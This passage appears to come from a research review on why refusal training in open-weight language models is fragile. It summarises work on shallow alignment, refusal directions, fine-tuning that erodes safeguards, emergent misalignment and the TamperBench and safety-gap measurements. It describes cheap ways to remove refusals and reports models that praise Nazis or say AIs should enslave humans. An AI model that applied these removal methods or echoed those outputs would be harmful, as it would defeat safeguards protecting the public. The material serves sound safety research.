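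The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

If training reduces the chance of a compliant opening to zero, the model never gives a harmful answer, even if it would always continue with one after such an opening. Ordinary training puts little pressure on what follows a compliant opening. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

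More recent work derives the same pattern from the mathematics of training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under stated conditions, that if the first update leaves a model's predictions late in a response close to the base model's, every later update will also change them only slightly. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues, less formally, that a reasoning model can learn to produce refusals from surface cues because refusals are nearly all alike, and that the training signal then fades before the model has learned much about what makes a request harmful.

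Fine-tuning also weakens refusals by changing the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the largest corrections were to those tokens, and harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They then repeated the training with a penalty on changes, applied mostly to the first five tokens. Harmful answers reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is better evidence than the divergence measurements that refusals depend on the first few tokens, because protecting those tokens would otherwise achieve little. The penalty suits hosted fine-tuning services, where the provider chooses the training method, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

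*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that shallow refusals inevitably emerge when a model learns to write one token at a time. Other results suggest that shallow refusals depend on the training examples and the training goal. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and the trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout its answers to safety prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but places the change in a short assessment that the model writes before deciding whether to answer, rather than in the opening apology.

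Teaching a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer doesn't necessarily make its refusals survive further training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training.

### Refusals that depend on a small part of the model

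A model's activations at any moment can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as its language or tone. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, which had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed activity along this direction, and refused harmless ones when they increased it. Gemma, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

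Later studies found that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing unsafe requests and refusing unclear ones, and finds that each has its own direction. Yet pushing a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Five dimensions out of thousands is also still a small part of the model for further training to disrupt.

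Refusals also depend on a small share of a model's weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scored the weights of two Llama-2 chat models by their importance for refusals and for general ability. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but not for much else. Removing them cut the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 100% to under 10%, with only a mild loss of general ability.

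Changing a small region of a model's weights can be enough to break refusals, but freezing that region may not protect them. Wei and colleagues froze 67% of a model's weights, chosen for their importance to safety, then trained it on 100 ordinary instruction examples. The model still failed to refuse 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) goes further and disputes that safety occupies a separable part of the model at all.

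There is also a puzzle about harmless training. If refusals depend on so few directions, training on something unrelated ought to miss them. Imagine that 1,000 directions matter in a model with 7 billion weights. A random change to the weights would have only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation based on curvature. Training may start out in a direction that has nothing to do with safety, but the slope it follows changes as the weights change, and this can bend its path towards the sensitive region. Under their conditions, the distance moved into that region grows at least as fast as the square of training time *t*, and the harm grows with the square of that distance:

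loss of safety ∝ λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴

Here λ is how sharply safety falls off in the sensitive directions, and γ is how strongly the new task bends the training path towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss of safety by at least 16. The result covers only early training, and its main version assumes the model starts out perfectly trained for safety.

Springer and colleagues call the loss inevitable when their conditions hold, but those conditions can't always hold strongly enough to matter in practice. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using harmless data. In 54 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by less than ten percentage points or not at all.

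Cao and colleagues tested whether the other 84 had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On each original model they fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's activations to score how harmful a request is. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well in all 138 fine-tuned versions as it had in the originals. One of those versions complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

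The change came a few formatting tokens later, where the model computes the first token of its answer. The separation between harmful and harmless requests at that point fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Across all 138 versions, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). Some change there is normal after fine-tuning. A probe for the length of the request also got worse, but its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely.

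This fits earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), which found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The result also connects the small-region explanation with the shallow one, since the damage appears exactly where the model forms the opening of its answer. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Even so, the result makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for the accidental loss of refusals.

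It also suggests that a provider could protect a customer's fine-tuned copy by running a classifier, like those OpenAI uses on its larger models, on the copy's activations. The classifier might keep working after harmless fine-tuning if it used activations from the request, but it would probably miss many harmful requests if it used activations from the start of the answer and kept the threshold set before fine-tuning.

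### Drift back to pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, put the weakness down to quantity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. A model has limited room, so it fits a large dataset at the expense of a small one. Pretraining data vastly outweighs safety data. Ji and colleagues prove that when a small amount of new data arrives, the fit to the safety data worsens faster than the fit to the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly

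k = size of pretraining data / size of safety data

One theory attributes the weakening to "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. In this theory, the pretraining and alignment datasets are like two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more. The proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learned the datasets together, although developers train on them one after another.

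Their experiments test the idea more directly. In one, they saved snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and earlier snapshots to imitate later ones. Training loss was lower when the later snapshot imitated the earlier one in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but one was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target texts, so part of the gap may exist only because one text is easier to predict.

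In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer but lost that safety faster, before the decline levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If that holds generally, small, cheap models should lose their safety training less sharply than large ones, but the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion weights.

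*LoX* (2025) appears to contradict Ji and colleagues, reporting that models with more safety training kept more of their safety after fine-tuning. The two findings may be compatible because the experiments differed. *LoX* used 22,500 to 65,600 safety examples and tested the models by training them on school mathematics, whereas Ji and colleagues used far fewer safety examples and then trained on unsafe answers. More safety training may help prevent accidental loss of safety but still be quick to undo in an attack.

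Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a different account of the rebound. In their analysis it depends on how safe the model currently is and how uniform its answers are. In the simplest case, the rebound at one token is

R = −p Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) Σbⱼ²

where *p* is the probability that the answer will turn out safe, the *a*'s are the next-token probabilities among safe answers, and the *b*'s are those among unsafe ones. A negative R pulls the model towards unsafe answers. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten openings. If every safe answer starts with the same token, R = −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the safe answers are also spread evenly over ten openings, R = −0.08.

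Under this theory, stock refusals are especially fragile, and a developer could make refusals last longer by varying their wording. Huang and colleagues' experiments with more and less varied data are consistent with this. The formula also gives a very unsafe model a positive R, so the pull is not always towards pretraining, and "drift back" describes only the case that worries developers most.

Huang and colleagues also found that a model which had lost its safety training relearned it faster the second time. A provider or an honest customer may therefore be able to repair accidental damage with little training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea of elasticity to individual training examples to choose which ones to train on.

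### Why undoing costs less than building

TinyLlama, a small open-weight model in Ji and colleagues' experiments, illustrates the scale. The table assumes each example is 325 tokens long, the length of a refusal that Qi and colleagues print.

| Stage | Examples | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | – | 3,000,000,000,000 |
| Safety training, largest set | 10,000 | 3,250,000 |
| Unsafe training, largest set | 2,000 | 650,000 |
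| Unsafe training, smallest set | 100 | 32,500 |

Pretraining used about 900,000 times as many tokens as the largest safety set and about 90 million times as many as the smallest unsafe set. Commercial developers probably use much more safety data, but they also pretrain on more tokens. The computation required differs in a similar way, because training a given model takes more computation when it processes more tokens.

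Undoing a refusal takes far less training than pretraining because the model can already produce both the refusal and a compliant answer. Fine-tuning only has to make the compliant answer more likely, whereas pretraining has to build up language, facts and skills from nothing.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference in bits. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then examines how short the program can be if it can use a trained model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. A model with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, roughly 40,000 times as much.

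They studied mathematics, translation and following instructions, not refusals. A small change to a model isn't always enough, either. Models fresh from pretraining often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to do their best, and critics of the hypothesis point to tasks on which performance keeps improving with a lot of further training. A small change is enough only if the model already has the ability. This is the argument for filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, since an attacker would then have to teach the model the subject.

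### Proofs of impossibility and records of failure

No safeguard in downloadable weights can stop someone who is able to train an equally good model from scratch. Nobody has proved in general whether a safeguard can make misuse cost nearly as much as training that model.

The nearest thing to an impossibility proof covers safeguards that work by slowing down later training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a standard result about the number of steps *k* that the best method of its type needs on a well-behaved problem:

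k ≥ √(2LD²/ε) − 1

D is the distance from the starting weights to the target weights, ε is the error the trainer will accept, and L measures how sharply the training loss can curve. If a developer makes L four times as large, this bound roughly doubles. Rosati and colleagues built a defence on that principle, then proved that an attacker who knows enough about it can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the added size grows only linearly. The proof applies to a broad class of such defences, including their own, but does not rule out safeguards that work in some other way. They also note that no existing method for resisting fine-tuning had a theoretical guarantee.

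Removing information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a simple model that contains no information about the harmful task and still learns it in a single step. Two sets of weights can also produce identical answers but learn at different speeds. In short training runs on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, limited to 293 updates, switching to an equivalent set of weights could erase or reverse the advantage of the model trained on filtered data. This result undermines one interpretation of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, but it doesn't prove that filtering fails.

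The other evidence against durable refusals is a record of failures. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that the protection from six defences against malicious fine-tuning erodes when the same training continues for longer. Because refusals are weak, *SDD* (2025) instead aims for a model that loses its general abilities when someone trains it maliciously, so that it can't follow any instructions, harmful or not. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models and describe the field as nascent. None of these results applies to safeguards that run on the provider's own machines.

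## Experiments with harmless fine-tuning data

Customers who fine-tune a model for ordinary work can weaken its refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's hosted service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used three public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images. After one pass through the data, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

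| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The damage was uneven. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, whichever dataset the researchers used.

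Stanford HAI concluded in its 2024 brief on this work that most fine-tuning tends to remove a model's safeguards. Later experiments support a narrower claim, because some kinds of harmless data weaken safeguards much more than others.

### Which data weakens refusals

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned 138 models, including a set that allows a direct comparison of datasets. They trained each of seven chat models three times on each of five datasets, using the same LoRA method with 1,600 examples and 200 steps per run. Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in all 21 of its runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15 of 21. The median rise was 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca.

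Fine-tuning on two datasets with narrower tasks, school mathematics and medical exam questions, mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, began to plan a bank robbery on request after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics. The one exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics.

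The effect also varies by model. The three instruction datasets raised compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% in Qwen3-32B. The smaller Qwen3-8B reached 23% to 34%. Safeguards therefore weakened more in the smaller Qwen model, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues saw when they trained on unsafe answers.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) came closer to what a real customer would do. They fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, tried several settings, and kept the version that was most accurate at the task. Training often raised accuracy a lot. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 46% to 68% on school mathematics. They then sent the models 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from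 Meta, judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers it judged harmful.

| Model | Before | Mathematics | Science | Multiple choice | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The share of harmful responses fell in 5 of the 16 cases and rose by less than three percentage points in another 8. Qwen3-4B started out much less safe than the other models, and fine-tuning on three of the four tasks made it safer.

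The two highest scores probably consist mostly of false alarms. The multiple-choice data taught models to reply with a single letter, and some then replied that way to everything, including harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter such as "C" gives no help with a harmful request.

Even when answers are coherent, the result can depend on the test and the judge. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) and less safe on another (BeaverTails-Intent). As Llama-3.2-1B trained for longer on Alpaca, Llama Guard rated its answers as less harmful, but a second judge, which only checks whether a model complied, counted more compliant answers. The two judges can both be right, since a model can answer a harmful question with harmless information.

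### How the training is run

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report far larger safety losses. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, or about 25 steps. The share of requests that got harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. With LoRA on the same examples, the rates were 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, both lower than before training. LoRA's advantage shrank with more data. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen.

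The full fine-tuning in this experiment was harsh enough to damage Llama's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, dropped from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A customer who checked the model's work would probably discard it, so these runs are better evidence about careless training than about typical custom models. But full fine-tuning seems to be riskier than LoRA even with gentler settings. Cao and colleagues used a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and their fully fine-tuned models still complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

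Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per adjustment) generally did more damage. Training for longer did not reliably make things worse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness generally rise during the first one or two passes through the data and then fall. Much of the damage comes early, so stopping early is a poor way to protect refusals. In the runs of Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of the 200 steps.

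Harmless examples can also resemble harmful ones in their effect on the weights. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely the change each would make to the weights matched the change from openly harmful examples. Training Llama on the 100 least similar examples gave 52.7% harmful answers, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A second ranking method gave a smaller gap, and on a version of Llama with extra safety training, the least similar examples did slightly more damage than random ones. Picking examples carefully may reduce the loss of safety, but it won't prevent it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another predictor from earlier work, the similarity between a customer's data and the data the developer used for safety training.

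Some of the loss is due to chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Compliance differed by a median of 5 points between otherwise identical runs, and by as much as 26.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals so that it does harm when asked, and it can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call the second effect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. This data isn't harmless, but it has nothing to do with violence or politics, and a company with an archive of old, carelessly written code might have similar data.

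The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and recommendations to commit crimes. The rate after fine-tuning was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and lower for the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

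Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. A model trained to comply with harmful requests didn't show the same broad misalignment either. The insecure-code models mostly still refused openly harmful requests, so a customer who tested only refusals could miss the problem.

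The 20% rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose its eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They wrote 240 new prompts and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy of the same model trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one.

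In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car repair and other subjects. Each set of wrong answers made the model more misaligned than insecure code had. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure.

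These datasets are mostly synthetic, with deliberately bad answers written by a language model. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. It is therefore still unclear how often ordinary customers cause broad misalignment by accident.

### Do small models become misaligned?

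Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect of insecure code grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67) and was near zero in the smallest models (4 billion and 8 billion weights). But reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, including the small ones, and again the larger ones were worse. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues that used models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. In that work, a 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent.

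Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that it always misbehaves. The table gives each model's average, from the smallest model to the largest.

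| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. That may be progress, but Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the LoRA add-on did not change some components in 48 of its 64 layers. Ministral's score may be too high, since it also lost almost seven points of general ability, and a less able model gives more wrong answers. Each combination had only one training run. Of the eight behaviours, answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shifted least on average.

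Differences in fine-tuning data explain much of the disagreement about model size. Averaged over these eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although it did make the models discriminate more. Small models do become misaligned, but usually after training on bad advice rather than insecure code.

### Explanations and repair

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas. In their account, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains, who are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. Training on bad advice strengthens the villainous personas, which then influence the model's answers to other questions. To test this, they split GPT-4o's activations into separate features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One of these features is most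 active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning this "toxic persona" feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is strong evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment, though other features produced other kinds of bad behaviour.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead treats the effect as erosion of the model's existing safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein offer some support for this, as they found that models that started out better behaved got worse by more. But erosion can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared in models with little safety training to erode. Betley and colleagues produced it in a base model, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse.

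Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misaligned answers. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the model repaired this way remained more likely to write insecure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how general this is. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) likewise found that further harmless training repaired only part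 of the damage in a model that handles images. A customer therefore can't count on a few good examples to fix a misaligned model.

### Protections for well-meaning users

The simplest protection is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning the model on Alpaca alone raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 refusal examples added, the rate rose only to 19.7%, so the examples prevented just under half of the increase. Adding 1,000 examples did no better.

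Safety training after fine-tuning may work better. Guo and colleagues used only 10 safety examples to bring harmful answers down to 0% in models that had stopped refusing harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, the models needed 50 safety examples. They mostly kept their general abilities, although one Llama version lost 10.6 points on a reading test. A model that refused everything would also score 0%, so anyone using this method should check that the model still answers harmless requests.

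Another approach limits changes to the weights that matter for safety. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after the developer's post-training and uses the difference as a guide to which weights those are. If part of a customer's LoRA add-on differs too much from that guide, SafeLoRA keeps only the portion that matches it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on their four models. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the safest setting cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but it also cut accuracy from 68% to 50%, losing most of the benefit of training. A milder setting cut harmful answers to 3.2% and kept accuracy at 68%. On science questions, SafeLoRA lowered the same model's accuracy from 74% to 70% and raised harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7%. SafeLoRA can help, but a customer can't know in advance whether it will.

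Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early can prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through training and concluded that early stopping was unlikely to be a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of seven cases, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. The method never worked for medical advice, where misalignment appeared early. A copy that passes such a test may also have slight misalignment that the test was too weak to detect.

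Customers of hosted services often can't choose among saved copies, but some can lower the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein cut it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task but found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

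Since none of these methods is reliable, customers need to retest the exact model they plan to use and read some of its answers, in case the judge is scoring nonsensical answers. They also need more than one kind of test. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 fine-tuned models that had become broadly misaligned or less truthful, and only 5 of them had both problems.

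## Experiments with deliberate removal of refusals

Someone who wants a model without refusals can choose training data for that purpose and keep trying until the model complies. This takes very little data. In the same 2023 study that tested harmless data, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on 10 harmful examples, and it then answered harmful requests, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

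Removing refusals also takes little money. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used a single GPU (the type of chip on which most AI models run) and less than $200. Their altered copy of the 70-billion-weight model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities.

*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing refusals from models of roughly equal general ability took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from an ordinary fine-tuning run that took 24 GPU-hours on a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a model with 65 billion weights would need about 65/7 × 24 ≈ 223 GPU-hours. Some of the later reduction came from better small models, because by 2024 a model with 8 billion weights could match the older one with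 65 billion. Pretraining that older model took more than 100 GPU-years, several thousand times the 2022 estimate for removing refusals.

Removing refusals stayed cheap for much stronger models, although the best recent figure comes second-hand. In April 2026, researchers from Constellation, Brown University and other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found its dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they then fine-tuned it with less than $500 of computing. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-drafted newsletter, reports that about ten hours of work cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% and left its core abilities intact.

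### TamperBench's search for the worst case

The early studies used different attacks, models and tests, so it was hard to tell whether some models resisted tampering better than others. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test many models in the same way. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Two kinds train the model on harmless data, as an ordinary customer might. Six train it on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights.

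That makes 189 pairs of a model and a kind of tampering, each with 40 trials, for 7,560 trials in all. The score for each pair is the highest from any trial that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro result by no more than a tenth. This measure is deliberately pessimistic, since most trials do less damage than the one selected, but anyone who has the weights can run a search too.

Every model's worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Their averages across the malicious kinds of tampering were nearly as high, between 0.82 and 0.85, so an attacker doesn't need to find the best method. Averaged over all the models, the six kinds of harmful training scored between 0.76 and 0.84. LoRA, which needs less compute than full fine-tuning, scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning.

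Post-training had opposite effects on how harmful two model families were after tampering. The post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base models at all four sizes tested. The version with 4 billion weights, for example, averaged 0.76 for harmfulness across malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base model. It refused more often and gave less useful answers. The post-trained Llama-3 models were more harmful than their base models, clearly at 1 billion weights but only slightly at 3 billion and 8 billion. They refused about as often as the base models but gave better answers to harmful requests.

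As the Llama result illustrates, post-training teaches a model to be helpful as well as to refuse, and the helpfulness remains after the refusals are removed. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because Alibaba has not published the details of its safety training, and because the worst-case scores (0.85 against 0.89 for the 4-billion-weight model) differed much less than the averages did.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests, with 30 trials each, on two larger models. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, while the 8-billion-weight models in the same families scored 0.81 and 0.83. After a second kind of tampering, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. The larger models were no harder to strip of their refusals in these tests, but two models and two kinds of tampering are limited evidence for a general rule.

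TamperBench has other limits. It covers safeguards that rely on refusal and leaves out models that never learned dangerous material. Its main results are for models with up to 8 billion weights, which are much smaller than the strongest open-weight models. Its harmfulness score doesn't measure whether an answer would work in a laboratory.

### The safety gap

A model that answers every harmful request is only as dangerous as its answers are good. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* therefore measures willingness and knowledge separately and multiplies them:

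effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions about a dangerous subject that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of harmful requests that it agrees to answer. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance increases when someone removes the safeguards.

Two hypothetical models could both comply with 5% of harmful requests as released and 95% after tampering, even if one contained much more knowledge than the other.

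| Model | Accuracy | Capability as released | Capability after tampering | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.63 |
| Weaker | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.36 |

As released, the two models look almost equally safe. The difference in what they know shows up only once they stop refusing.

The researchers tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They measured accuracy with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but require expert knowledge related to such weapons. On its biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance with requests about biological weapons was typically below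 5% in the original models and reached up to 95% in the altered ones. Effective capability, which depends on both accuracy and compliance, therefore stayed below 0.05 for most original Llama models whatever their size, but grew with size in the altered models. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception because it complied unusually often even before tampering.

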